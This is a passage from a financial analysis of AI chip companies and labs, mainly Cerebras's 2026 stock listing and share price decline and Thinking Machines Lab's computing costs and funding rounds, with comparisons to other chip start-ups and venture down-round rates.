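Over the two years, the contract's loss and gain nearly cancel out, leaving a net cost of $38 million. The adjusted loss more than tripled as Cerebras built its cloud business. After direct costs, Cerebras kept 61 cents of each dollar of revenue from cloud and related services in 2024, but only 30 cents in 2025. For hardware, the figure rose from 35 cents to 43, making machine sales more profitable per dollar of revenue in 2025. Cerebras was nevertheless moving towards renting its machines out, because OpenAI wanted to rent them.

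### From a private valuation to a listing

A private round sets a valuation for the whole company, which is hard to compare with a share price. At the end of 2025, Cerebras had about 224 million shares, counting employees' options and stock units. Dividing its September 2025 valuation of $8.1 billion by that number gives a price of about $36 a share.

The February 2026 price is less certain. Investors put in $1 billion, so the existing shares were worth about $22 billion. That comes to about $85 a share if the valuation counted OpenAI's warrant and $98 if it did not. Two later prices suggest this range is about right. AWS's warrant, agreed in March, is priced at $100, and Forge's *Cerebras stock*, a page on a marketplace for private companies' shares, estimated the price at $102.34 on 4 April.

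Cerebras then raised the price of its listing twice. It first expected to sell shares at $115 to $125, according to Barchart's *Cerebras Stock Will Ride the AI Wave With Innovation-Driven Growth*. Cerebras' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), filed on 11 May, gave a range of $150 to $160. Two days later the company set the price at $185. It sold 34.5 million shares, including those the banks had an option to buy, and raised $6.4 billion. By comparison, all the preferred shares it had ever sold were on its books at $1.9 billion at the end of 2025.

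When Cerebras listed, its preferred shares converted into common shares, and their holders lost the right to get their money back first. Every share now has the same claim on the company's value, so Cerebras's stock market value doesn't have the flaw that Gornall and Strebulaev found in private valuations, although it can be wrong for other reasons. Voting rights still differ. The shares that existed before the listing carry 20 votes each, and those that OpenAI and AWS can buy carry none.

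The preferred shares were on the books at an average of about $15.50 each, and at the listing price they were worth roughly 12 times that. At the end of 2025, employees held 28.4 million options with an average exercise price of $4.97. Even at $99.56 a share, those options would be worth about $2.7 billion.

### The first day and the fall

The shares rose by nearly 70% on their first day, 14 May, to close at around $310. Investors who bought in the listing made about $125 a share. If Cerebras had sold its 34.5 million shares at the closing price, it would have raised another $4.3 billion. But there probably weren't enough buyers for that many shares at $310, and the price has since fallen far below that.

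Barchart's *Wedbush Thinks Cerebras Stock Is Ready for More Upside* (2026) put the company's value that day at roughly $95 billion. Counting only the 219.6 million shares that existed after the listing, it was about $68 billion. The higher figure must also include options, stock units and warrants that had not yet become shares, for a total of around 305 million. Later reports count only existing shares, so comparing the $95 billion with the $24 billion reported in late November gives a fall of 75%, although the share price fell 68%.

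| Date | Price per share | Company's value | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | About $36 (estimate) | $8.1bn | Private round |
| February 2026 | $85–$98 (estimate) | About $23bn | Private round, after the OpenAI contract |
| 13 May 2026 | $185 | $40bn | Listing price set |
| 14 May 2026 | About $386 at the highest | $85bn | First day of trading |
| 12 August 2026 | About $262 | About $60bn | Close before second-quarter results took effect |
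| 11 November 2026 | About $102 | About $25bn | Day before the Microsoft announcement |
| 30 November 2026 | $99.56 | $24.2bn | Day before the Nvidia announcement |
| 1 December 2026 | About $125 during the day | About $30bn | Nvidia partnership |

The shares fell after each of the company's first two quarterly reports, even though business was growing. In June, Cerebras (2026) announced first-quarter core revenue of $191.3 million, up 92% from a year earlier, and the shares sank, according to Wheatley's *Shares of AI chipmaker Cerebras sink following first earnings report* (2026). In August, Cerebras (2026) raised its forecast of core revenue for the year to between $880 million and $890 million. The next morning the shares were down 11% at $232.98, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras (CBRS) Drops 11% After Q2 2026 Earnings Miss* (2026).

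The shares fell most in the ten weeks after that. By 22 October they had lost 40% since the listing, according to 每日经济新闻's *AI芯片公司Cerebras盘初跌超5%* (2026). The Chinese newspaper does not give the starting price, but if it used the $185 listing price, the shares were at about $111.

### Third-quarter results and the Microsoft deal

On 12 November Cerebras reported its third-quarter results and announced Microsoft as a customer. The shares rose almost 18% in late trading (Wheatley, 2026, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*). Core revenue rose 70% from a year earlier and beat analysts' forecast of $214.7 million. Cloud revenue more than tripled to $141.9 million, while hardware revenue fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million.

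Cerebras lost 67 cents a share. Wheatley describes this as the loss before costs such as share-based pay, but it is more likely the loss under standard accounting rules, as 24/7 Wall St. treats it. Share-based pay was $155.1 million, three times the total for 2025. Many employees' shares had depended on a listing, so Cerebras could start counting their cost only after May.

Excluding share-based pay and the warrants, Cerebras made a core net profit of $29.8 million, according to 证券时报's *发布利好，英伟达竞争对手，盘后暴涨超18%* (2026). But its adjusted operating margin was –14%, or an operating loss of about $32 million. Roughly $60 million must have come from outside operations, most likely from interest on the money raised in the listing, since $6 billion at 4% a year earns $60 million a quarter. The core profit is therefore weak evidence that the chip business makes money.

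第一财经's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026) reports a gross margin of 20%, below the 35.7% analysts expected. Some of the gap comes from the warrants, because deducting them from revenue also deducts them from profit. Adding them back gives a margin of about 32%.

Investors seem to have cared more about the forecasts. Cerebras expected core revenue of $310 million to $330 million in the fourth quarter, above the $271 million analysts had forecast, and $940 million to $960 million for the full year. It aimed to triple the full-year figure to about $2.9 billion in 2027.

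Little is public about the size of the Microsoft deal. Cerebras's backlog, the value of orders it has yet to deliver, rose only from $25 billion in August to $26 billion at the end of the third quarter. Chief executive Andrew Feldman said Cerebras had signed with Microsoft a month before the announcement, and the quarter had already ended when it signed, so the $26 billion probably doesn't include that deal. Wheatley takes the slow growth in backlog as a sign that the newer deals may be small, which may be true of those other than Microsoft's. Feldman told CNBC that revenue from the Microsoft deal could begin in the first quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026).

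Cerebras now depends on OpenAI instead of Abu Dhabi. Oracle plans to offer Cerebras's technology from 2027, but if nearly all of the OpenAI contract is still undelivered, it makes up more than three quarters of the backlog.

### Why Cerebras needs more money

Six months after Cerebras raised $6.4 billion, Feldman told analysts that the company was considering its financing options. By a rough calculation, its funds would not cover the cost of fulfilling a $20 billion contract. Cerebras forecast in August that its core gross margin for 2026 would be a little over 40%. At a margin of 40%, the contract would cost $12 billion to fulfil. The listing left Cerebras with about $5.8 billion after fees and employees' taxes, and the February round and OpenAI's loan added $2 billion. With the $700 million it held at the end of 2025, that makes $8.5 billion.

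Cerebras will owe some of the $12 billion, such as electricity and rent, only as OpenAI pays its bills. But Cerebras has to build the machines first, and it also needs machines for AWS, Microsoft and Oracle.

The lower share price makes it much more expensive to raise that money by selling shares. Raising $2 billion at August's price of $262 would have taken 7.6 million new shares. At $99.56 it would take 20 million, which would increase the total number of shares by 8%. A listed company can see its price without waiting for a funding round, but its existing shareholders still give up more of the company if it has to sell shares when the price is low.

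Borrowing is now a realistic alternative because Cerebras has contracts to show lenders, but the value of those contracts as security depends on whether OpenAI can pay and whether Cerebras delivers on time. New customers could also pay in advance, though Microsoft and Oracle may want warrants in return, as OpenAI and AWS did.

### Contracts or the market

Cerebras's valuation rose from $8.1 billion to $23 billion more because of its OpenAI contract, worth more than $20 billion, than because of the wider market. Nvidia's deal with Groq came in the same months, but SambaNova, which had no comparable order, still had to accept about a quarter of its 2021 share price in February 2026. If investors had wanted to own any company with an inference chip, SambaNova should have done much better.

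The rise from about $100 a share in early April to $185 in May is harder to attribute to contracts, because OpenAI and AWS had both signed by March and private buyers knew about both deals when Forge estimated the price at $102. The first-day jump came from demand for the shares, since nothing about the business changed between the evening of 13 May and the afternoon of 14 May. SambaNova's value also rose nearly sixfold between February and July, so investor demand for inference-chip companies was probably raising both valuations by then.

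The share price also fell because investors would pay less for each dollar of expected revenue. At $262 a share in August, Cerebras was worth about 72 times the core revenue it expected for 2026, compared with about 25 times at the end of November. (Both figures use 243 million shares, the number implied by the company's value on 30 November.) Over that time, the share price fell 62% even though expected revenue rose 7% and no major customer is known to have cancelled an order.

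The general fall in chip shares that autumn explains only part of Cerebras's decline. Nvidia's shares peaked in October, and by 22 October Cerebras had apparently already lost more than half its August price. On 11 November Nvidia was about 29% below its peak, while Cerebras was 74% below its own, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Stock Adds 12.7% but Remains About 45% Below IPO Price* (2026).

Cerebras's first share prices may have been too high because few shares were on sale. The public bought only 16% of the company, and many other holders had agreed not to sell for a while, so buyers in May had to compete for a small supply. As those restrictions end, more shares can reach the market, and the price can fall even if the business is doing well. It is unclear how much of the autumn fall this explains.

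Announcements in November and December moved the share price sharply, but all of the gain from the results and the Microsoft deal was gone within about two weeks. The shares were at about $102 the day before the Microsoft news. They had fallen to $94.24 by the last trading day before 30 November, then rose to $99.56 on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Systems Rises 5.65% Yet Closes Below Daily EMAs* (2026).

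Nvidia announced a multi-year partnership with Cerebras on 1 December (NVIDIA, 2026). Nvidia's chips will process the prompt and Cerebras's will generate the answer, as in SambaNova's design with Intel. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership* (2026), Cerebras's shares rose about 26% during the day, which added more than $6 billion to the company's value. At about $125, they were still a third below the listing price.

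The companies disclosed no financial terms, according to The News International's *NVIDIA and Cerebras team up on disaggregated AI inference for agents* (2026), so investors could not have based the $6 billion on a known order. They may have concluded that Nvidia was less likely to drive Cerebras out of the market, since Nvidia already sells its Groq-based LPX racks and could have offered customers only those. Nvidia's shares also rose nearly 5% before trading opened, so a general rise in chip stocks may explain a little of the gain.

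Three days later, investors learned that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast, according to 每日经济新闻's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售* (2026). An index of chip companies fell 6.4% that day. For most of those companies, the news was a sign of weaker demand, but Cerebras was more directly exposed because OpenAI accounts for most of its backlog, is also its lender and could become one of its largest shareholders. OpenAI is contractually bound to pay, but if it runs short of money it may ask for later deliveries or lower prices, and Cerebras would find it hard to refuse.

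## Thinking Machines Lab: paying for research computing

OpenAI's orders make up most of Cerebras's backlog because AI labs need enormous amounts of computing, and they pay for much of it with investors' money. Even a small lab needs billions of dollars. Former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab in San Francisco in February 2025, and it had only about 120 employees in March 2026. It raised $2 billion before it had a product. In late 2025 it sought up to $5 billion more at a valuation of at least $50 billion, but it did not complete that round. By November 2026 it was reportedly close to raising about $5 billion at a pre-money valuation of $40 billion.

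### What a lab uses computing for

Thinking Machines does not design chips, so it does not pay for masks or wafers. Its largest cost is probably time on other companies' chips. Researchers use some of that time to train many small models and test which changes are worth making to a large one. The lab then uses more time to train the model it will release, and to answer each customer request after the release.

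The final training run can be surprisingly cheap. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes the lab's first model, which has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion of them for each token. The lab pretrained it on 45 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion = about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

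A GPU with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, working at 40% of that speed, would need about 7.7 million hours to complete the run, and 10,000 of them would need a month. At an assumed rent of $3 per GPU-hour, the run would cost $23 million, about 1% of the $2 billion round.

Experiments can easily cost more than that. Suppose researchers try 200 ideas in runs a hundredth the size of the final one, then test the best 20 at a tenth of the size. Each set uses as much computing as two final runs, so the project, including the final run, costs $115 million. If the next model has three times as many active parameters and trains on three times as much data, it needs nine times the computing. With experiments in the same proportion, that project costs just over $1 billion. These proportions are invented, and the estimate leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, but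 it shows how a lab with few staff can spend billions.

Serving customers can also become more expensive as models improve. Sacra's *Thinking Machines* cites tests of Inkling 2 Small, which the lab released in November 2026. The model scored 31 on a broad index of AI ability, 18 points higher than its predecessor. But it produced about 150,000 tokens per task, up from 37,000, and the cost per task rose from $0.20 to $1.18. Customers pay by the token, so the lab can recover the added cost only if they think the better answers are worth a higher bill.

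### Why labs reserve computing in advance

A large training run needs thousands of connected GPUs for weeks at a time. Labs can't count on finding that many free when they want them, so they reserve clusters for long periods and owe the rent whether they use them or not. Without these commitments, a lab could cut its spending more easily than a chip company, because it could train a smaller model, whereas an unfinished chip is useless.

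A cluster of 20,000 GPUs at $3 per GPU-hour costs 20,000 × 8,760 hours × $3 = $526 million a year. For a lab with 120 employees, that is $4.4 million per employee. The table shows how long $2 billion would last if the lab spent it only on computing.

| Cluster | Rent per year | How long $2bn lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 GPUs | $526m | 3.8 years |
| 60,000 GPUs | $1.58bn | 15 months |
| 330,000 GPUs (about one gigawatt) | $8.67bn | Less than 3 months |

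The gigawatt row assumes 3 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the servers and cooling. In March 2026 Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced that it would deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin hardware over several years, starting in early 2027. The newest chips would probably rent for more than $3 an hour. Buying one gigawatt of the machines instead would cost the lab $30 billion, at the $30 million per megawatt assumed for Groq's expansion.

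Reports leave it unclear how much of the hardware the lab will own. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia makes ‘significant’ investment in Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines* (2026) reports that the lab will buy billions of dollars' worth from Nvidia. Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) describes a commitment to use the computing, in which case another company could buy the hardware and rent it out. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the lab has also signed a multibillion-dollar deal with Google's cloud business. These commitments almost certainly exceed the $2 billion the lab raised in 2025, so it will need more investment, loans or much more revenue to meet them.

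### The seed round and the failed attempt at $50 billion

The lab closed its first round quickly. In June 2025, Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported that the lab had raised nearly $2 billion at a $10 billion pre-money valuation. In July, the lab announced a $12 billion valuation. The price had probably not changed, because $10 billion plus the $2 billion of new money is $12 billion, though SiliconANGLE (2025) described the new valuation as an increase from the $10 billion under discussion. The new investors bought about a sixth of the company, which had not announced a product. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and Nvidia and its rival AMD took part.

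That October the lab launched Tinker, a service for adapting AI models to particular tasks. Customers supply the data and write the training code, and the lab runs it on its own clusters. According to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*, the lab was soon looking for up to $5 billion for research, hiring and computing, at a valuation of at least $50 billion. That was more than four times the July valuation.

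Co-founder Andrew Tulloch had already left for Meta. In one week in January 2026, five more employees left, including two more of the six co-founders, Luke Metz and the chief technology officer, Barret Zoph. Four of the five went to OpenAI. *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus* (The Decoder) cites a report that investors had grown uneasy. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) describes the departures as part of a wider fight between AI companies over researchers.

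Losing researchers is especially damaging for a lab with one product, because their knowledge is much of what investors pay for. But the departures are probably not the only reason the round failed. The lab had already been seeking the money for about two months when they happened, and $50 billion was a high price for a company whose only product adapted other companies' models. Investors were also willing to value the lab at $40 billion later, even though about a third of the original team had left by May and another co-founder, Lilian Weng, left in July. In the meantime, the lab had released Inkling and hired Soumith Chintala, who helped create the widely used AI software PyTorch, to lead its technical work.

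### The talks of autumn 2026

On 3 September, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that the lab wanted at least $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion. The venture firm Accel, a seed investor, was in talks to lead the round. The Information then raised the amount to between $5 billion and $6 billion and added that Nvidia would supply about half. Many outlets had already repeated the smaller figure, according to The Next Web's *Thinking Machines is in talks to raise $6bn, The Information reports* (2026).

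Thinking Machines would sell 2.4% of the company to raise $1 billion at that valuation, or 11% to raise $5 billion. The Next Web argues that the larger amount makes the plan for a gigawatt of computing much more realistic. But if the machines cost $30 billion, even $6 billion would pay for only a fifth of them.

The details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had described the talks to its own investors. The firm was well placed to know about them, but it also benefits when a high price raises the apparent value of its stake.

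The $40 billion price was high compared with sales. One reporter on the story put the lab's annualised revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and TechCrunch put it at more than $100 million. The Next Web therefore calculates that the price was between 80 and 400 times revenue. Cerebras, by comparison, was worth about 25 times its expected 2026 revenue at the end of November.

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Outcome |
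|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $2bn | $12bn post-money | Completed |
| Late 2025 to January 2026 | Up to $5bn sought | At least $50bn | Did not close |
| March 2026 | Not published (from Nvidia) | Not published | Completed |
| September 2026 | $5bn–$6bn sought | At least $40bn pre-money | In talks |
| November 2026 | About $5bn | $40bn pre-money, about $45bn post-money | Reported close to completion |

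On 9 November, Realiteti's *Mira Murati drejt një tjetër suksesi* (2026), an Albanian-language summary of a Business Insider report, said the round was nearly complete and Accel was still leading it. The price had held since September even though Nvidia's shares had fallen sharply. The round's closing is unconfirmed, and the investors' terms, such as liquidation preferences, are not public. Sacra's profile of the lab covers its November model but lists only the seed round. This is only weak evidence that the new round is unfinished, because the profile also omits Nvidia's March investment.

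### Why a missed target is not a down round

The $50 billion valuation was only an asking price, like the $600 million reported for Rain AI. If the new round closes at $40 billion, the lab will have sold shares for less than it wanted but much more than in 2025. An investor who put $200 million into the seed round owned 1.67% of the lab. If the lab had issued no shares since, that stake would be worth $667 million at $40 billion. It would have been worth $833 million at a pre-money valuation of $50 billion, but the investor has not lost the difference, because nobody offered the higher price.

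A failed attempt to sell at a higher price does not trigger anti-dilution clauses either.

Nvidia's investment in March 2026 makes it uncertain how the new round's price compares with the last one. The lab and Nvidia called the investment "significant" but published neither its size nor its price. If Nvidia paid more per share than investors would pay in the new round, the new round would be a down round, and outsiders could not tell. A price that high seems unlikely, since the lab had failed to raise money at $50 billion two months earlier, but strategic investors sometimes accept a price that others have refused.

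Missing the target delayed the lab, but unlike Rain AI, it had enough money left from its previous round to get through the delay. Another long delay will be more dangerous once the bills for its computing commitments start to arrive.

OpenAI also missed a target in 2026. *OpenAI in Talks With UAE Funds to Anchor $30 Bn Financing Round* (Negi, 2026) reported that in October the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) described the reported result a month later. The valuation was 11% below the target, and the amount raised was 63% below. Unless more money follows, the smaller amount matters more than the lower valuation, because a lab has to pay its computing bills whatever its valuation is.

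### When the supplier is also an investor

Nvidia is paying Thinking Machines, its customer, and much of that money is likely to return to Nvidia as payment for chips. The same could happen after Nvidia's planned investment in Groq. In the Cerebras deal, by contrast, the customer, OpenAI, lent money to its supplier.

Suppose Nvidia invests $2.5 billion at a post-money valuation of $45 billion, which buys 5.6% of the lab. The lab spends the $2.5 billion on Nvidia systems that cost $750 million to make. Nvidia has its cash back, and its shares, with a headline value of $2.5 billion, have cost it $750 million in manufacturing. It breaks even if the lab turns out to be worth $13.5 billion, not much more than its 2025 valuation. Accel sells the lab nothing, so it breaks even only if the lab is worth $45 billion.

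On these figures, Nvidia's willingness to invest is poor evidence that the lab is worth $45 billion. Accel's willingness is better evidence, although Accel also has an earlier investment to protect.

However, the calculation assumes that Nvidia had chips to spare and that the lab would not have bought them without Nvidia's help. If chips are scarce, Nvidia could have sold the same systems to someone else for $2.5 billion in cash, so supplying the lab costs it the full $2.5 billion. Nvidia too then needs the lab to be worth $45 billion. The strength of the case against these deals therefore depends largely on whether demand for Nvidia's chips exceeds supply.

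Critics worry that investors mistake Nvidia's own money for independent demand. The Next Web describes Nvidia as "buying its own demand" and argues that the market has treated this circular spending as growth rather than risk. Two days after the report on Thinking Machines, Nvidia also appeared as an investor in the data centre company Nscale. If demand for AI fell, Nvidia could lose chip sales and the value of its stakes in its customers at the same time.

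This criticism will matter little if the lab's own customers eventually pay for the computing, even though Nvidia helped fund the first machines. The lab is still far from that point. Annualised revenue of $100 million to $500 million would cover 1% to 6% of the rent on a gigawatt of computing capacity, though the lab will add that capacity gradually and its revenue may grow.

The arrangement also has a reasonable defence. Sacra lists access to computing as one of the lab's main risks, because the big cloud companies that control much of the supply give priority to their own AI projects. An investment from Nvidia could help the lab get chips that it would otherwise struggle to secure. Nvidia also shares the risk of failure, since its shares in the lab could become worthless, while a supplier that sells chips for cash loses only future orders. Nvidia presents its investment as support for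 American developers of open models, which anyone can download. The lab's Inkling is one such model, although the lab earns nothing when people run it elsewhere.

Thinking Machines' bigger problem may be its dependence on Nvidia. The partnership includes work on training and serving systems designed for Nvidia's chips, which could make switching to AMD's expensive. If Nvidia supplies half of the money in this round and then declines to join the next, other investors may think less of the lab, even if Nvidia's only reason is a fall in its own profits.

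### What Murati controls and what investors can influence

Murati's vote on the board outweighs those of all the other directors combined, according to Maginative's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Raises $2B for Thinking Machines*. If there were four other directors with one vote each, Murati would have at least five votes and could approve a plan they all opposed. Directors who represent investors therefore cannot use the board to replace Murati as chief executive or to force a sale of the lab.

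Investors may still have rights as shareholders. Venture contracts commonly require preferred shareholders' approval for a sale of the company or for new shares that rank ahead of theirs. The lab's contracts are private, so it is unclear how many of these rights its investors have. The Next Web concludes that new investors would have limited recourse if they disagreed with Murati.

A dominant investor also has influence that does not depend on votes. It can pay in tranches with conditions on each one, or refuse to join the next round. Nvidia can also offer better or worse chip prices and delivery dates, as far as its contracts allow. Murati can outvote every director who objects to her choice of supplier, but the lab still needs a supplier willing to deliver on terms it can afford.

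A board vote also could not keep Zoph and Metz from leaving. Investors who accept a founder's control are betting on the founder's judgement and ability to keep the team together, and the January departures gave them reason to doubt that ability. But the lab grew from about 30 employees to 120 in a year, and a source close to the company told Axios that it had hired more people from top labs than it had lost to rivals.

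### Labs that raised what they wanted

Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, also raised $2 billion, at a valuation of $32 billion compared with $12 billion for Thinking Machines. If both valuations include the new money, investors received about 6% of Safe Superintelligence and about 17% of Thinking Machines. Neither lab had released a product, so the difference probably reflects investors' views of the founders and their research plans.

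Mirendil, another San Francisco lab, offers a more recent contrast. It launched in June 2026 with a $200 million seed round at a valuation of about $1 billion, and Nvidia later joined as an investor. In September it was reportedly seeking up to $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation. In November it announced that it had raised the full $1 billion (Rojas, 2026, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*). The venture firm Kleiner Perkins and the investment firm Clearlake Capital led the round, and Google took part.

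Mirendil did not publish the valuation, so it may have accepted a lower one to get the money. If the valuation was $5 billion, Mirendil's share price rose at least fourfold in five months, about the same increase that Thinking Machines sought in late 2025. That would suggest that something other than the size of the increase kept Thinking Machines from raising the money. It wanted up to five times as much as Mirendil, which fewer investors can provide, and it lost two co-founders while seeking it.

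## What the cases share, and how typical they are

The table compares Thinking Machines with the other six companies. For SambaNova, it uses the 2021 valuation as the peak. That valuation later fell, although investors now value the company at $11 billion.

| Company | Peak valuation | Revenue at the time | Next price | Largest or lead funder | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphcore | $2.77bn (2020) | $10m in 2019 | $500m–$600m reported sale (2024) | Ontario Teachers' led the last round | Owned by SoftBank |
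| Rain AI | $115m (2022) | None, no chip on sale | None; it had asked for about $600m | Prosperity7 led the 2022 round | Nearly all staff laid off |
| Hailo | $1.2bn (2024) | Not published | Tens of millions, reported sale (2026) | Delek was among the largest shareholders | Owned by Microchip |
| SambaNova | $5.1bn (2021) | Not published | About $1.7bn, estimated (February 2026) | SoftBank's Vision Fund 2 led the 2021 round | Raised $1bn at $11bn |
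| Groq | $6.9bn (2025) | About $500m forecast for the year | $17bn for a licence, then $3.5bn for the rest | Disruptive | Cloud company without most of its engineers |
| Cerebras | About $85bn (May 2026) | $510m in 2025 | $24.2bn (30 November 2026) | Stock market investors | Listed and independent |
| Thinking Machines | $12bn (July 2025) | None, no product yet | $40bn before new money, reported but unconfirmed | Andreessen Horowitz led the seed round | Independent |

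Revenue is a poor guide to these valuations. Investors paid 277 times revenue for Graphcore and, at the highest price, 167 times for Cerebras. Changes in expected revenue also explain the changes in price poorly. Groq's share price more than doubled in the year it cut its revenue forecast by three quarters, and Cerebras's fell 62% in the autumn of 2026 while its forecast rose.

Weak sales hurt Graphcore and Hailo the most, because both had been selling finished chips for years and investors could see that customers were not buying them. Thinking Machines was only five months old when it raised $2 billion, so it had no sales record for investors to judge. Rain had no sales record either, but it was eight years old and had postponed its first chip.

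No public evidence shows that any of the six chip companies got into trouble because its chip did not work. This is surprising, since only 5% of the designers in the Siemens survey said their first silicon was ready for production. But companies seldom announce a failed chip, and outsiders can mistake the failure for a delay or a shortage of cash.

Investors' enthusiasm best explains the fastest changes in valuation. SambaNova's share price rose nearly sixfold in five months, far more than its known orders could justify. The Information reports that venture investors are keener on chip start-ups than they have been in years, partly because of Nvidia's deal with Groq. The high price of that deal therefore raised what investors would pay for other companies.

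A short runway mattered mainly because it limited how long a company could wait for that to happen. SambaNova's shareholders advanced it money two months before the Groq deal, in October 2025, but Rain had laid off nearly all its staff six months before the deal. Rain might have failed even if it had lasted until the market improved, because it had no finished chip to offer.

Groq's valuation halved for a different reason, because Nvidia had already paid shareholders for most of what the company owned.

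### Companies that raised money without a crisis

All seven companies are in the table because something unusual happened to them, so counting how many did badly would exaggerate the risk. Other chip designers raised large sums in the same market at high or rising valuations.

| Company | Round | Valuation | Previous valuation | Product at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenstorrent | $1.5bn, October 2026 | $6.2bn | $2.6bn (December 2024) | Servers shipping |
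| FuriosaAI | $620m, autumn 2026 | About $2.9bn | $735m | Chip in mass production |
| Etched | $500m, January 2026 | More than $5bn | Not published | Chip still in development |
| Fractile | $720m, November 2026 | About $7bn | Not published | First chips planned for 2027 |

Tenstorrent, run by the chip architect Jim Keller, sells AI servers and licenses its designs to companies such as Samsung. Its headline valuation has risen 138% since December 2024, but $1.5 billion of the new figure is cash from investors in the latest round. Before that investment, the existing shares were worth $4.7 billion, up 81% over the same period if Tenstorrent issued no other shares in between.

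Tenstorrent discussed a takeover with Intel and Qualcomm before it chose to raise money instead, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Tenstorrent raises $1.5 billion to challenge Nvidia on AI chips*. Keller said investors became interested after a demonstration in May, when the servers ran models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and after shipments began. SambaNova also talked to Intel before finding investors, so companies that end up raising an ordinary round can come close to a more dramatic outcome.

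FuriosaAI is a Seoul company that makes a chip for inference. Its headline valuation roughly quadrupled, while its share price rose about threefold by the same calculation. It began mass production in January 2026 and plans to make 20,000 cards this year, according to Rojas (2026), in *A Seoul chip startup closed a $620 million round this fall*. The company says its chip serves twice as many users per kilowatt as an Nvidia card, but that card is designed for workstations and isn't Nvidia's best data centre product.

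Etched is designing a chip that runs only transformers, the type of model behind ChatGPT. It had raised almost $1 billion by January, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI chip unicorns Etched.ai and Cerebras Systems get big funding boost* (2026). Investors in the round reported there bought less than 10% of the company, while Tenstorrent's investors bought 24% and FuriosaAI's 21%. Tenstorrent and FuriosaAI, which both have products on sale, have more reliable headline valuations than Etched because investors bought a larger share of each.

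Etched may have gained more since then. Huxiu's *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元，美国风投资金转向AI算力与国防产能* (2026), a Chinese review of the American venture market, describes an AI chip company, apparently Etched, whose valuation doubled in 26 days. A large order or a second bidder could double the price that quickly, but a chip design cannot improve that much in so short a time.

Some reported rounds, including Rain's Series B, were still under negotiation. Nuvacore, which designs general-purpose processors, was close to raising $200 million or more when The Information wrote about it, only three months after announcing its seed round.

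New Market Pitch, which sells market research, gives a longer list in *AI Chip Startup Funding 2025-2026* (2026). It looked for every announced share sale by designers of data centre AI chips between July 2025 and 8 June 2026, and found 15 by 11 companies, worth $11.75 billion in total. Cerebras raised 65% of the money, partly through its stock market listing. The other 12 rounds have a median of about $310 million. They include $500 million for MatX, $275 million for d-Matrix and two rounds totalling $650 million for Rebellions, another Korean company.

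Thirteen of the 15 sales were by companies that had raised money before. One of the two exceptions, Unconventional AI, raised $475 million in its first round.

This list is biased in the opposite direction from the seven cases because it includes only companies that found investors. Rain and Hailo are missing, though Hailo would have been left out even if it had raised money, because the list excludes edge chips. Three of the six chip companies studied here lost their independence or nearly all their staff after failing to raise enough money. The proportion among all AI chip start-ups is probably lower, but calculating it would require a list of the companies that tried to raise money and failed.

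### How common down rounds are

Completed down rounds are fairly rare. Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026) found that they made up 11.4% of rounds in the first quarter of 2026, about the same as in 2019 and 2020 and down from a peak of 22% in 2023. Carta's report for 2025 had already put the rate below 14% at the end of that year. The law firm Fenwick (2026) also found fewer down rounds in early 2026, at both early and later stages.

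These rates leave out companies that could not raise money at any price. Suppose 100 companies look for investors. Thirty find none, 62 raise money at the same price or a higher one, and eight accept a lower price. The published rate would be eight out of 70, or 11.4%, even though 38 of the 100 companies either raised nothing or accepted a lower price.

From January 2025 to November 2026, the seven companies completed nine private rounds, not counting SoftBank's payment to Graphcore, which it already owned. Eight could be compared with an earlier price, and only SambaNova's February round was clearly a down round. That rate of one in eight is close to the one Carta reports for all start-ups, although Rain and Hailo collapsed in the same period.

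Some companies also hide down rounds they have completed. Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan writes in PitchBook-NVCA (2026), a survey of the American market, that undisclosed terms often accompany down rounds, flat rounds or extra protection for investors. She says nondisclosure remains unusually common among start-ups without a strong AI story or a leading market position. SambaNova withheld its February valuation even though it had an AI story.

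Sales of existing shares between investors show larger drops from old valuations. *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026) reports that shares in companies that last raised money in 2021 sell at a 59.1% discount. Intel's offer for SambaNova was 69% below the startup's 2021 valuation, which is low but fairly close to that discount. The comparison is rough because Intel's offer was for the whole company and included its debt, while the share sales may involve common shares with fewer rights.

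AI companies receive most venture money, but estimates of their share vary widely by source. The table includes two figures from Crunchbase, another data company. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) reports AI's share, and Huxiu reports the share of billion-dollar rounds.

| Measure | Figure | Coverage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down rounds | 11.4% of rounds | Companies on Carta, first quarter of 2026 | Carta |
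| AI companies | Over 60% of money | Companies on Carta, first quarter of 2026 | Carta |
| AI companies | 86% of money, about 43% of deals | United States, first half of 2026 | PitchBook-NVCA |
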